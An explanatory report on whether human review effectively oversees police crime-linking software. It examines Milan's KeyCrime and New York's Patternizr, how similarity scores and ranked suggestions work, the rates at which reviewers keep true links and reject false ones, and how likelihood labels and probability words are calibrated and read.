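# Does human review effectively oversee police crime-linking and prediction software?

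## What is crime linking, and what is the human reviewer asked to decide?

Crime linking, which researchers usually call crime linkage, is the practice of judging from behaviour, place and time whether separate offences had the same offender. Police use it mostly when they have found no DNA or fingerprints at a crime scene. A set of offences by the same offender or group is a series (the New York police say "pattern"). For decades analysts found series by memory and by searching files. Software now does part of that work by comparing a new offence with thousands of past ones and proposing which of them had the same offender, as KeyCrime has done for the police in Milan and Patternizr for the police in New York. A person then accepts or rejects each proposal, and police forces rely on that step to keep the software's mistakes out of their investigations.

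Linking is attractive because a small share of offenders commit much of the crime. Tonkin (2024), in *Tackling prolific serial offenders through crime linkage*, attributes more than half of UK crime to 9% of offenders. Investigators who recognise a series can combine evidence, such as a partial number plate from one crime and a shoe print from another, and separate teams can work together. Tonkin, a criminologist who helps to build linking software for British police, explains that investigators often fail to recognise a series because there are millions of crimes a year, there are few analysts, and search systems are rarely based on good research.

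### The search for a series

The analyst usually starts from a single case, the index offence, and compares others in the database with it. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The analyst reads the index offence closely, lists the behaviours that the offender seems likely to repeat, searches for past offences that show them, and then reads each candidate in full against the index offence. The British database of sexual offences by strangers holds about 37,000 cases, too many for anyone to read in full. In New York, investigators relied largely on memory and looked mainly at recent reports from their own precincts, so a burglar who crossed a precinct boundary was hard to notice. This account comes from *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns*, in which Chohlas-Wood and Levine describe the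 software they built for the city's police.

Crime linking assumes that an offender acts in similar ways from one offence to the next (behavioural consistency) and that other offenders act differently (distinctiveness). Both must hold. A burglar who always walks in through an unlocked back door is consistent, but if half the burglars in town do the same, the habit does not help identify him. Porter (2014), in *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage*, adds a third assumption, that police observe and record the behaviour accurately. Poor records make a consistent offender look erratic.

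Tests of these assumptions show that offenders are somewhat consistent and that some behaviours are better clues than others. *Linking Crimes Using Behavioural Clues* (Bennell, Mugford and colleagues, 2014) collected 146 accuracy results from 19 studies. Each result gives the chance that a random pair of crimes by one offender looks more alike than a random pair by different offenders, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. About half (49%) lay between 0.7 and 0.9, and another 36% lay between 0.5 and 0.7. *The Psychology of Linking Crimes*, a review of the research, found more consistency in behaviour the offender initiates than in behaviour that depends on the situation. For example, a burglar's choice of location is a better clue than the items stolen, which depend on what was in the house.

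Even these middling figures may overstate how well the method works. Most of the studies used solved series, and police may have solved them because the offender was so consistent. Evidence from rape kits that had gone untested for years also suggests that offenders are less consistent than solved series indicate. *Understanding the Geography of Rape through the Integration of Data* recounts that the serial offenders identified through those kits often attacked both strangers and acquaintances, and that their victims varied in age and even gender. *The practice of crime linkage*, a 2019 literature review, also cautions that support for the two assumptions is not direct evidence that linking helps in practice.

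### How software scores a pair of burglaries

In an invented example, the index offence is a burglary in which someone lifted a whole pane of glass out of the kitchen window of a semi-detached house early on a Tuesday afternoon. Nine days earlier, around noon on a Sunday, someone had burgled another semi-detached house 600 metres away in the same way.

A program does not read these reports as an analyst would. It turns the pair into a short row of differences and matches. Porter, who worked with 10,675 break-ins from Baltimore County in Maryland, used seven: distance, days apart, difference in time of day, difference in day of the week, and whether the type of property, the point of entry and the method of entry matched. The program then works out how much more often such a row turns up when the offender is the same than when the offenders are different. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes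 factor:

Bayes factor = P(evidence | same offender) ÷ P(evidence | different offenders)

The numerator of the Bayes factor captures consistency and the denominator captures distinctiveness. Porter gives an example of why a common behaviour is weak evidence of a link. If half of all burglars force their way in, a quarter of unrelated pairs of burglaries will both involve force by chance. If 40% of same-offender pairs both involve force, the Bayes factor is only 0.40 ÷ 0.25, or 1.6. By contrast, if only 2% of burglars lift out a pane, two unrelated burglaries will share that method 0.04% of the time. If 1% of same-offender pairs share it, the factor is 0.01 ÷ 0.0004, or 25.

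In the simplest kind of model, the program multiplies the factors together. With made-up values of 8 for the short distance and 3 for the nine days, the invented pair scores 8 × 3 × 25 = 600. Multiplying assumes that the clues are independent of one another, which Porter acknowledges is probably untrue. Neighbouring houses tend to be of the same type, so counting both closeness and a matching property partly counts the same fact twice. The score of 600 also doesn't give the probability that the same person committed both burglaries, because that depends too on how rarely two burglaries share an offender. In Porter's test, 564 of 446,985 pairs of solved break-ins had an offender in common.

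The program repeats the calculation for every past offence and sorts the pairs by the result, called the similarity score. Each pair near the top is a suggested link. Patternizr calculates its score differently, by combining the votes of many decision trees, but it also gives the user a ranked list.

The true link may not be near the top of the ranked list. Porter tested this by removing one offence from a known series and checking where the model ranked it. When only one index offence remained to search from, the missing offence ranked first in 26% of series, in the top five in 43% and in the top fifty in 69%. In about three series out of ten, a reviewer would therefore have had to read past the fiftieth entry to find it. The model's real performance could be a little better, because some of the unsolved crimes ranked above the missing offence may also have belonged to the series.

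The other feature is which clues most affect the score. In one of Porter's models, distance and days apart accounted for about 95% of the predictors' influence, and method of entry for 0.04%. That model would have given the invented pair a high score mainly because the two burglaries were close in place and time. Burglaries by two people who had never met would also score high if they happened on the same streets in the same fortnight. Other programs weigh the clues differently, but a reviewer who takes a high score to mean "same technique" could be quite wrong about what the score is based on.

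### Why crime linking counts as predictive policing

The term "predictive policing" covers crime linking as well as tools that do rather different things. It has been used this broadly since at least 2013, when Perry and colleagues wrote the guide *Predictive Policing* for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Their definition covers statistical predictions that help police to choose targets for intervention and prevent crime, "or solve past crimes", and that last phrase includes crime linking. Chohlas-Wood and Levine open with the same definition and place their own tool under it. *Algorithmic Policing*, from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, points out that the law does not define the term.

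The best-known prediction software forecasts where crime will happen. PredPol, once the most widely used product in the United States, marked boxes about 500 feet across on a map where it predicted property crime. Other software scores people. Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored residents from 0 to 500 on their predicted likelihood of involvement in violence, as shooter or victim. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, from the R Street Institute, a US policy institute, covers both kinds and describes the identification of who committed past crimes as "less a forecast than an investigative aid".

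A reviewer can, at least in principle, check a suggested crime link against evidence, which is mostly not possible with a forecast. The link is already true or false when the reviewer reads it, and DNA, camera footage or a confession can sometimes show which. But if a street is forecast to have a raised risk of burglary tonight and no burglary happens, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, and the patrol it prompted may have prevented one. These kinds of output can overlap in practice, since analysts can use a series of linked crimes to predict where the offender will strike next, and a link to a solved crime points to a named person.

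### From the screen to an arrest

Suppose the earlier of the two hypothetical burglaries is at the top of the list. An analyst compares the two reports and decides whether to accept the link. This is the first point at which a person can reject the link, and the easiest, because the police have not yet acted on it.

If the analyst accepts the suggested link, the two burglaries become a proposed series. In New York, the series stays preliminary until a specialist unit approves it, and it can then pass to a detective squad. Chohlas-Wood and Levine rely on these "several levels of expert human review" to keep a plausible but wrong suggestion from leading to enforcement. Detectives may then merge the two inquiries, and a commander may send patrols to the surrounding streets around midday. If one of the burglaries already has a suspect, the link also connects that person to the other. Questioning,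 a search and an arrest may follow, though a detective, a supervisor or a prosecutor could still stop the process at any of these steps.

A proposed link can be rejected at several stages, but these checks are unlikely to be equally good. Only the analyst judges the link before anyone has endorsed it. Later reviewers receive a series that a colleague has already endorsed, and unless they go back to the original reports, they may be checking little more than that colleague's confidence. No one at any stage reviews a link that never appeared on the analyst's screen, such as one to an offence ranked four-hundredth.

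A false link joins crimes committed by different offenders. Detectives then pool evidence about two people, so an accurate description from one scene may rule out the real culprit at the other. Someone arrested for the first burglary is questioned about the second, and police overlook the second burglar. AlgorithmWatch lists surveillance, visits at home or at work, questioning and arrest among the results of false suspicion generated by algorithms. Its examples come from systems that profile people, but a false link that leads police to a named person can have the same results.

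Porter's figures suggest how many people that could involve. He used the linking model to rank known offenders as suspects for new series, and at one cut-off the list typically held about 30 names. The true offender was on it only about 4% of the time, largely because nine in ten of the new offenders had no arrest in the earlier data. A false link could also affect later cases. Patternizr was trained on ten years of patterns that investigators had put together by hand, so a mistake that a reviewer accepts today could become a training example for a later version.

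A missed link is a true link that the software did not suggest or the reviewer rejected. Two teams then each hold half of the evidence, and the offender goes on offending. The harm falls on future victims, so it is easy to overlook in any single case. But Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Statistical Crime Linkage* that law enforcement's top priority is often not to miss linked victims, and the researchers tuned their own models accordingly. This means lowering the threshold for suggesting a link, which produces more false links for the reviewer to sort out.

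### What would make the review effective

Makers and users of linking software offer three reasons to trust this arrangement. The first is likelihood labels (graded words, colours or bands), which show how probable the program rates a link. The second is user validation, which requires an officer or analyst to accept or reject each suggested link before anyone uses it. The third is visible analytic steps, which show the features, weights or processing stages behind the output. The tool that Woodhams and colleagues developed with Britain's National Crime Agency has all three. It shows a probability between 0 and 1 beside a bar and colours five cells to show what contributed to the score, and the analyst makes the final decision. Labels and visible steps can help the person who validates a link, but they cannot stop the link from being used.

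Whether the reviewer provides any oversight depends on the share of true links they keep and the share of false links they reject. Review is effective when the reviewer rejects false links much more often than true ones, so that police act on fewer errors. An invented list of 20 suggested links, 4 true and 16 false, shows why both rates are needed.

| Reviewer | True links kept | False links rejected | What reaches the investigation |
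|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 4 of 4 | 0 of 16 | 4 true, 16 false |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 4 | 16 of 16 | nothing |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 2 of 4 | 8 of 16 | 2 true, 8 false |
| Can tell them apart, imperfectly | 3 of 4 | 12 of 16 | 3 true, 4 false |

The reviewer who accepts everything passes on exactly what the software produced, which is the same as having no reviewer. The one who rejects everything lets no false link through, but leaves the force where it was before it bought the software. Judd and colleagues similarly point out that a model that catches every link is useless if it cannot also reject some pairs. The reviewer who tosses a coin looks diligent because half of the suggestions are thrown out, but one in five of the remaining links is true, just as before. In all three cases the two rates add up to 100%, as they do on average for anyone whose decisions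 are unrelated to the truth. A reviewer provides oversight only when the total is higher. The last reviewer's total is 150%, and three in seven of the remaining links are true.

A police force cannot show that its officers catch errors by reporting only how often they reject suggested links. It would also need to know which links they rejected.

The best-known threat to effective review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook what it leaves out. Accepting output too readily makes the outcome in the first row of the table more likely. The table doesn't cover the harm from overlooking omissions, which occurs when an analyst who used to search the files reads only the software's list.

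Either rate is hard to measure because someone has to know who committed both crimes. Police usually know this for solved cases, though Bennell and colleagues warn that solved series may be the easy ones. Police most need the software for unsolved cases, where they may be unable to tell a wrong acceptance from a right one for years.

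## How do the Milan and New York systems put a person between output and action?

KeyCrime in Milan and Patternizr in New York both left a person to decide which crimes belonged together. In Milan, a team of four officers linked the crimes and sent forecasts based on those links to patrols. In New York, an analyst picked crimes from a ranked list, and a specialist unit then reviewed the choice. Accounts of the two systems contain far more about how often the software helped than about how often a reviewer caught a mistake.

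### From the victim's phone call to the patrol in Milan

Mario Venturi, a Milan police officer who had spent years investigating shop and bank robberies, noticed that the same robbers kept coming back and using the same methods. He wrote the KeyCrime software in his spare time and let the city's police use it for free. It became fully operational in January 2008. *Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2019) describes how the police ran it.

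After each robbery of a business, the team collected the official report and any camera footage. They telephoned the victim the next day, which allowed time for the victim to recover from the shock and remember more. Venturi had standardised these interviews, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The Rise and Fall of a Predictive Policing Pioneer*, a history of the company he later ran. The team recorded the robbers' apparent age, height, build, hair and clothing, their weapons, and the make and number plate of any vehicle.

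An operator then compared the new robbery with earlier ones. Venturi told AlgorithmWatch that the software searched for similarities and showed the user any it found. One screen displayed the details of different robberies together, including photographs. As Mastrobuoni understood it, the software could not match the photographs automatically, so the operator had to match them. Without photographs, the operator could still link robberies by a rare physical feature. A link meant that two robberies shared at least one robber or vehicle, and the Milan police reported such links for 70% of robberies.

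Once the operator had established a series of robberies, the software predicted the next one, and the team sent the prediction to patrols in a written note. Mastrobuoni reproduces one of these notes in translation. It attributes 22 robberies to a group, describes two men in motorcycle helmets, and gives part of a number plate. It predicts that they will rob a supermarket between 5.30 and 7 in the evening, and names two neighbourhoods where patrols might find them. Police sometimes put undercover officers outside a predicted target and visible officers at the alternatives, to steer the robbers towards the trap.

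The note says that a mole below one man's lip could be a piercing, and it says only that the group "appears to be responsible" for the 22 robberies. But it does not tell the patrol which of the 22 links are well supported and which might rest on little more than a similar jacket. A patrol officer can judge whether a man on a scooter looks like the man in the photograph, but has no practical way to judge whether the same man committed all 22 robberies. The patrol would therefore probably have missed any false link that the operator missed.

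### How much is known about the safeguards in Milan

Mastrobuoni mentions no likelihood label in his description of the process. He treats a link as either made or not made by the operator, and the sample note has no percentage or grade for any link. The operators may still have had a score on their screens.

It is also unclear what an officer had to confirm. The operator took part in making each link, so a person did approve it, but Mastrobuoni does not mention a rule for how much had to match, a second officer who checked the operator's work, or a record of similarities that operators looked at and dismissed. Without such a record, even the police could not have counted the false links that operators rejected.

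The operator could see the facts of the robberies being compared, so they could object if the heights or scooters differed, for example. But those facts did not explain why the software picked one old robbery over another. The algorithm was proprietary, and Mastrobuoni did not have access to the part that predicted the robbers' behaviour. *AI and the Administration of Criminal Justice in Italy*, by the law professors Gialuz and Quattrocolo, reports that the later version of the software, DELIA, used machine learning and that more detailed technical information was not available.

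The company's website might have filled some of these gaps, but AlgorithmWatch found it offline. Asking the police may not help much either. *Predictive policing in action* (Gatti, 2025) draws on first-hand information from Italian developers and police agencies, but it describes several of them as unresponsive and reports that police agencies argued for secrecy. Gatti also said there was "no systematic data from developers or users" in Italy, in a University of Turku article about his research, *Predictive policing based on algorithms causes concern, shows new study*.

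The company did advertise the value of links in court. On its website, quoted by Gialuz and Quattrocolo, it promised to help "convict perpetrators of their multiple crimes instead of just the last one". Gatti (2022), in *Monitoring the monitors*, found the same argument in the company's videos, which presented whole series as a foundation for the prosecutor's case. The operator's decision is therefore more serious than a choice about where to send a patrol, because a defendant could face charges for someone else's robbery if a prosecutor relies on a false link. Gialuz and Quattrocolo also list sexual violence and homicide among the crimes that DELIA covered, and they report that the city of Turin intended to use it against sexual violence on public transport.

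### Mastrobuoni's comparison of two police forces

Milan has two police forces, the civilian Polizia and the military Carabinieri, which do much the same work and use the same model of pistol and car. In 2008 and 2009 only the Polizia had KeyCrime. The forces divided the city into three sectors, two for the Polizia and one for the Carabinieri, and changed sectors about every six hours. The force that handled a robbery therefore depended on when and where it happened. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because its effect is similar to drawing lots. Mastrobuoni checked whether robbers had learned to strike in the Carabinieri's sector and found no sign that they had.

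Mastrobuoni still had to allow for the possibility that the Polizia were better at catching robbers. KeyCrime needs data on a group's earlier robbery to forecast its next one, so it can't help with the first robbery in a series. Any gap between the two forces' clearance rates for first robberies must therefore have another cause. Mastrobuoni subtracted that gap from the gap for later robberies, a method called difference-in-differences. He used the Polizia's definition, which counts a robbery as cleared if the police make an arrest before the same group robs again.

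| Share of robberies cleared | Polizia | Carabinieri |
|---|---|---|
| First in a series, 2008–2009 | 14.8% of 420 | 13.0% of 161 |
| Later in a series, 2008–2009 | 15.0% of 513 | 5.6% of 161 |
| Later in a series, 2010 | 13.5% of 288 | 11.6% of 129 |

The forces did about equally well on first robberies, but the Polizia did much better on later ones. Subtracting the first-robbery gap from the later gap leaves the Polizia with an advantage of 7.8 percentage points, usually rounded to 8.

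That estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The Carabinieri's 5.6% also represents only nine cleared robberies, so a few more arrests would have changed the result considerably.

Two further comparisons support it. Because the team telephoned victims the next day, patrols had no updated forecast when a group robbed twice in one day. The Polizia cleared fewer than 5% of these same-day repeats, but more than 15% of repeats that came a day later. The Carabinieri's rate showed no such rise, and the Polizia's advantage in this comparison was 13.3 percentage points. From January 2010, prosecutors forced the Polizia to share their forecasts with the Carabinieri. The Carabinieri did not disclose how they used them, but that year their clearance rate for later robberies roughly doubled and nearly matched the Polizia's. Mastrobuoni argues that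 it is hard to explain all of these results another way. That seems right, and KeyCrime probably did help the police catch robbers.

The evidence from citywide crime figures is weaker. Bank robberies in Milan rose until early 2008, then fell from about 1.4 a month per 100,000 residents to about 0.5 by 2011. The company's website claimed a 58% fall in shop robberies between 2008 and 2017. AlgorithmWatch notes that neither the Milan police nor the ministry has released data showing that the software caused the decline, and that robbery was falling across Italy in the later years. Mastrobuoni himself writes that a fall in crime would not be a powerful test on its own.

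### Why higher clearance rates do not show that officers caught false links

Mastrobuoni evaluated the officers and the software together, because they interacted constantly and the software was meant to support the officers. He measured the combined effect of the interviews, the footage, the operators' judgement, the forecasts and the notes to patrols. To measure the review separately, someone would have had to record the software's suggestions before the operators reviewed them and compare those with the links the operators kept. An advantage of 8 points could come from operators rejecting most of the false links, or from operators accepting every suggestion if the software's suggestions were already mostly good.

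An arrest does not confirm a link either. Suppose the team had wrongly merged two gangs that both robbed pharmacies in the same district at closing time. Police following the forecast would still have sent a patrol to the right streets, and any arrest there would have counted as a success for KeyCrime.

The conviction figures have the same weakness. According to the Polizia's data, police arrested close to 100 robbers in 2008 and 2009, and courts acquitted only one. But the Polizia also say that well over half of all arrests took place during the robbery or the escape. A robber caught that way can be convicted of that robbery whether or not he committed the earlier ones in the series.

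Mastrobuoni acknowledges that some links may be wrong. He argues that these errors would make the forecasts less accurate, and KeyCrime look less useful than it could be, unless they were related to which robberies the police cleared. His same-day comparison helps because it does not depend on knowing a robbery's exact place in its series. This is a reasonable defence of his estimate, but he gives no rate of false links.

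False links could also affect Mastrobuoni's evidence that robbers are predictable. He found that a group robbed its usual type of business 70% of the time, compared with the 5.5% expected if it had chosen at random among 18 types. If an operator is more willing to link two pharmacy robberies than a pharmacy robbery and a bank robbery, some of that consistency may come from the linking itself. Links based on a face or a number plate do not have this problem, but he does not report how many links were based on either.

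### The end of KeyCrime and the plan for Giove

The company KeyCrime was in liquidation by late 2024. AlgorithmWatch reports that it started in 2009 with €100,000, shut down in 2011 after three years of losses, and resumed in 2019 with about €1.2 million from investors. It then spent a year and a half on engineering and was about to start selling when the pandemic began. Venturi also blamed the wait for the EU's AI Act, though the losses began years before the Act was drafted.

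The idea outlasted the company through a planned national system called Giove (Jupiter). In 2020 the public security department of Italy's interior ministry indicated that it would base the system on the experience with KeyCrime. By June 2023 the ministry was preparing to share Giove with police headquarters across the country, according to L'Indipendente's *La polizia predittiva di Giove incombe sull'Italia* (2023). But in response to a transparency request that year, the police's Central Anticrime Directorate said that Giove was not operational and was still in a "feasibility study".

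Giove's status since then is uncertain. Gatti's 2025 study reports that the same department was planning new attempts to relaunch predictive policing. The government has also drafted rules on police use of AI, which reached the Senate in June 2026 as the *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). If Giove goes ahead, the ministry will have to decide how to record the operators' decisions, and it will have no published error rate from the Milan police's experience to start from.

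### From the seed complaint to a pattern in New York

The New York police began using Patternizr in December 2016. It covers burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies (thefts of more valuable property), with a separate model for each. In 2017 the department hired about 100 civilian crime analysts and trained them to use the tool in their daily work.

The analyst opens a crime report, which the department calls a complaint, and presses a button marked "Patternize". The developers call this complaint the "seed". The software has already compared it with the other recorded crimes of the same type, and it updates the similarity scores three times a day. The analyst sees ten results at a time, with the most similar first. Each result shows its similarity score and its distance and time from the seed, and a map shows where the crimes happened. The analyst can then read the full complaint for a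 result side by side with the seed.

An analyst who has a theory about the offender can also filter the list, for example to show only thefts from construction sites. The filter removes results without reordering the rest. This gives the analyst some control over the search, but it could hide a true link if the theory is wrong.

Chohlas-Wood and Levine tried to keep their models from relying too heavily on closeness in space and time, as one of Porter's models had. They trained the models on many unrelated crimes that had happened near each other, and adjusted the mix until the other features mattered about as much. Distance, days apart and the wording of the written narrative were all among the most important features.

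The analyst sees the distance and the time, and can read the narratives. Chohlas-Wood and Levine do not mention any display of how much each feature added to a score. Even their explanation of one successful match is partly guesswork. When an analyst entered a robbery in which a shoplifter stealing power drills attacked an employee with a hypodermic needle, Patternizr returned a robbery in a distant precinct that also involved a drill and a needle. The developers write that the algorithm "likely" found it because of the time, the weapon, the type of robbery and several matching words.

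In that case the analyst hardly needed an explanation, because both reports mentioned a drill and a needle, which is striking evidence in itself. Police added two more thefts to the pattern and arrested the offender, who pleaded guilty. An analyst comparing two ordinary burglaries a few streets apart has much less evidence and is more likely to rely on the score.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the developers note that it can naturally appear as a percentage. The models' training makes it doubtful that seven in ten pairs scored 70% are truly linked, though a user might well read the score that way. Linked pairs made up 0.2% of the burglary pairs in the training data but only about 8 in 100 million of all possible burglary pairs, so they were about 25,000 times as common in training. Unless someone corrected for this, the score will greatly overstate the chance that a pair is linked, but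 it can still rank pairs usefully.

The list also has a top entry even when there is no true match. The developers chose a ranked list over a minimum score so that analysts would always have a starting point. Only about 30,000 of the 200,000 to 400,000 complaints of each crime type belonged to a known pattern. Some of the others must belong to patterns that nobody has spotted, but many index offences will have no true match. In those cases the right decision is to reject every suggestion, which an analyst whose job is to find patterns may be reluctant to do.

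Chohlas-Wood and Levine do not say whether the specialist unit that approves the analysts' patterns rereads the original complaints, sees the similarity scores or looks for evidence against a link.

### What the New York tests measured

The developers tested each model on 150 patterns left out of its training data. They picked one crime at random from each pattern as the index offence and checked where the model ranked the others. They repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the results varied.

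| Crime type | Patterns completely rebuilt | Patterns with a match in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 37% | 82% |
| Robbery | 26% | 78% |
| Grand larceny | 27% | 76% |

The models completely rebuilt about a third of patterns, meaning that all of a pattern's crimes ranked above every unrelated crime. They rebuilt about four-fifths at least partly, but this required only one true match in the first ten results. A pattern of six crimes would count even if four of them were hundreds of places down the list.

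Chohlas-Wood and Levine also compared Patternizr with a simple imitation of the old method, which searched crimes in the same precinct, starting with those closest in time. Patternizr typically ranked the true matches higher, even though the comparison included only patterns within a single precinct, the condition most favorable to the old method.

These are respectable results for a search tool, and the developers think they understate its performance, because some of the "unrelated" crimes may be true matches that investigators had missed. The results could also overstate it. The correct answers were official patterns, so if investigators had put a crime in the wrong pattern, the test counted the model as correct for repeating their mistake. Every index offence also came from a known pattern, so the test could not show what the software suggests when a crime has no related crimes. No analyst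 took part, so the test measured only the quality of the list before review, which a reviewer could have made better or worse.

The fairness test also covered only the software's output. The developers left the suspect's race and gender out of the models and reduced map locations to squares more than nine miles across, so that a neighbourhood could not easily stand in for race. They drew 5 to 10 million pairs of crimes of each type and examined those with a similarity score above 0.5. Suspects of any given race appeared in these pairs no more often than in random pairs.

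This is some reassurance that the models do not favour pairs with suspects of a particular race. It does not show whether false links affect one group more, because the developers counted all high-scoring pairs without separating true links from false ones. The comparison with random pairs also relies on police records, so if victims or officers record suspects of one race more readily, both sets of pairs will contain the same distortion. The test did not cover which suggestions the analysts accepted, so it could not detect bias in their decisions.

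### Use in 2018 and the missing rejection rate

Between January and July 2018, users ran about 400 complaints a week through Patternizr, roughly 30% of all the burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies the department recorded. Civilian analysts accounted for about 80% of this use, and uniformed officers for the rest. Analysts created more than 90 preliminary patterns a week with the tool.

Chohlas-Wood and Levine write that this volume demonstrates the tool's value. It does show that people used the tool, but the figure counts acceptances made before the specialist unit's check. Dividing 90 patterns by 400 complaints does not give an acceptance rate, because an analyst may run several complaints to build one pattern, and each run returns a long list of suggestions.

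The developers do not report how many suggestions analysts rejected, how many preliminary patterns the specialist units turned down, or how many approved patterns later proved wrong. The department could probably have counted the units' rejections from its own files, since each preliminary pattern needed a decision. To judge the units' review, it would also have needed to know which rejections were right.

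Their account of Patternizr's use ends in July 2018, when they were considering a second version that could compare robberies with thefts. That version would have given analysts more kinds of suggested link to check. Their paper cannot show whether the department built it or still uses Patternizr.

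## What does a likelihood label tell an officer?

The maker of the software, or the police force that buys it, chooses the cut-offs that turn a similarity score into a likelihood label. Pairs of crimes that score above 0.7 might appear in red as "likely" links, pairs between 0.4 and 0.7 in amber as "possible" links, and the rest not at all. An officer who sees only the word or the colour can't tell what the cut-offs are or the reasons for them. Lungu and Johnson, two University of Virginia researchers who study police use of AI, write in a 2026 article republished by Salon that vendors or agencies set such cut-offs quietly, often out of public view.

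### Choosing the cut-off

A lower cut-off misses fewer links but produces more false ones, so whoever sets it has to decide how bad each mistake is. Judd and colleagues are unusually open about how they did this for their model of romance frauds, in which a swindler pretends to love the victim. They put the cost of a false link at £1,040, an official estimate of the cost of investigating a fraud. They put the cost of a missed link at £1,690, the median sum stolen in their data, assuming that an offender the police fail to identify will commit one more fraud. A missed link therefore counted about 1.6 times as much as a false one, and they combined that ratio with the rarity of linked pairs to set the cut-off.

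The researchers call this method crude and acknowledge it leaves out emotional harm and wider economic costs. It also counts a false link only as wasted police time, not as harm to the person police wrongly suspect. A force that weighed these harms differently would get different labels from the same scores.

With that cut-off, the model flagged 205 of 366 test pairs, and 15 of those flagged were truly linked. About 5% of all test pairs were linked, compared with 7% of the flagged ones, so a flagged pair was only slightly more likely to be linked. Even this may overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tuned their models on the same test pairs. The scores would also have given a reviewer little help in deciding which of the 205 to read first. Across all possible cut-offs, the model ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one about half the time, no better than chance. When the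 researchers ran it on 300 unsolved frauds, it flagged 17,729 of the 44,850 possible pairs, far more than anyone could investigate.

### When 70% means 70%

A cut-off only separates higher scores from lower ones. A label meant to show how probable a link is also needs to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the pairs given a 70% probability are actually linked. A developer can check this by collecting many past pairs that scored near 70% and finding out how many were truly linked. Scores can rank pairs well without being calibrated. If the developer halved every score, the list would stay in the same order, but the old and new scores could not both be calibrated.

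Some models do not produce a probability. Judd and colleagues chose a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between linked and unlinked pairs and by default outputs only yes or no. Methods exist for turning its output into "probabilities", but the researchers describe these as "unsupported by theory and unreliable in practice".

Other models need one more step. The invented pair of burglaries with the lifted window pane scored 600, which is a Bayes factor. To turn it into a probability, the program has to start from the odds that any two burglaries share an offender:

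odds after comparing the pair = odds before × Bayes factor

In Porter's Baltimore County data, those starting odds were about 1 to 790. Multiplying by 600 gives odds of about 0.76 to 1, or a probability of 43%. In the New York burglary data, where linked pairs were far rarer, the same factor would give a probability of about 1 in 21,000. If a program coloured every score of 600 red, officers in both places would see the same label.

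A label can also indicate only a result's position in the list. Every ranked list has a "top match", even if it contains no true link, but an officer could easily take the phrase to mean "probably the same offender".

Good labels would still be useful. An analyst who has time to read twenty reports should start with the most probable links, and Porter recommends his score partly because analysts can use it to investigate further only when it is high enough. A grade would also help people who never saw the list see which links are doubtful. If the Milan police's note about 22 robberies had marked six links as weak, a detective might have looked for camera footage of those six robberies before questioning anyone about them.

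### A "likely" link that is almost certainly false

Suppose a police database holds 10,000 past crimes, and the offender in the index offence committed five of them. The software finds 80% of true links, so it flags four of the five. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,995 crimes, which is about 100. The analyst has about 104 flagged crimes, and fewer than 4% of them are truly linked to the index offence.

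A better program might find the same four true links but wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest, or about ten crimes. The analyst would then have 14 flagged crimes, about 29% of them truly linked.

One guide to what "likely" would mean here is the probability yardstick, a fixed scale used by British intelligence analysts and published by the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives "likely" a range of about 55% to 75%.

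| | 1% of unlinked crimes flagged | 0.1% of unlinked crimes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True links flagged | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| False links flagged | about 100 | about 10 |
| Flagged links that are true | 3.8% | 29% |
| Term on the yardstick | "remote chance" | "unlikely" |

If either program labelled all its flagged links "likely", the label would be wrong by the yardstick. For the label to be correct, a program that found four true links could flag at most three false ones, or about one in 3,300 of the unlinked crimes.

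The first program is still a useful search tool. A crime picked at random from the database has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being linked to the index offence, while a flagged crime has a 1 in 26 chance, which is 77 times higher. An analyst can reasonably read 104 reports on that basis, but a detective should not arrest anyone on it, because 25 in 26 flagged crimes are not linked.

The 4% figure is an average over all the flagged crimes. A well-calibrated score would give a higher probability to a crime that also involved a lifted pane than to one that only happened nearby. Describing every crime above the cut-off with the same word hides that difference.

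A high accuracy figure can also hide the problem. The first program classifies 9,899 of the 10,000 crimes correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate. Reported accuracy also depends on the question the researchers set. *Advancing Crime Linkage Analysis with Machine Learning* (2024), a review of the field, describes an Italian study that linked homicides to the right series with 84% accuracy, using a set of 19 series. That figure does not give the chance that a new homicide belongs to any series.

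Real crime data give similar results to the invented example. Judd and colleagues report an accuracy of 82% and a false positive rate of 5% for one of Porter's models. Linked pairs are so rare in his data that the 82% must be the share of true links found. At those rates, the model would flag about 460 linked pairs and 22,300 unlinked ones among Porter's 446,985 test pairs, so only about 2% of the flagged pairs would be linked.

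### How people read probability words

An officer can misunderstand even a well-chosen label. The yardstick is meant to prevent this by tying each label to a range of probabilities, so that officers in any force can tell from a report how certain its author was. It runs from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) through "highly unlikely" (10–20%), "unlikely" (25–35%), "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%), "likely" or "probable" (55–75%) and "highly likely" (80–90%) to "almost certain" (95% and above). The College of Policing's *Intelligence management authorised professional practice* (2025) calls it the agreed standard for intelligence analysis in the UK. This guidance is for analysts, so a software maker may use "likely" differently.

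Intelligence organisations adopted scales like this after the failures that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Dhami and Mandel, 2021, *Words or numbers?*). PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. That reason is weaker for linking software, which has already calculated a number. Replacing the number with a word loses information, although this does little harm if the number was badly calibrated.

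*There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports an online quiz by Kucharski in which more than 5,000 people put numbers on 19 likelihood phrases. Their answers to the same phrase varied widely. Publishing an official scale doesn't necessarily fix this disagreement.

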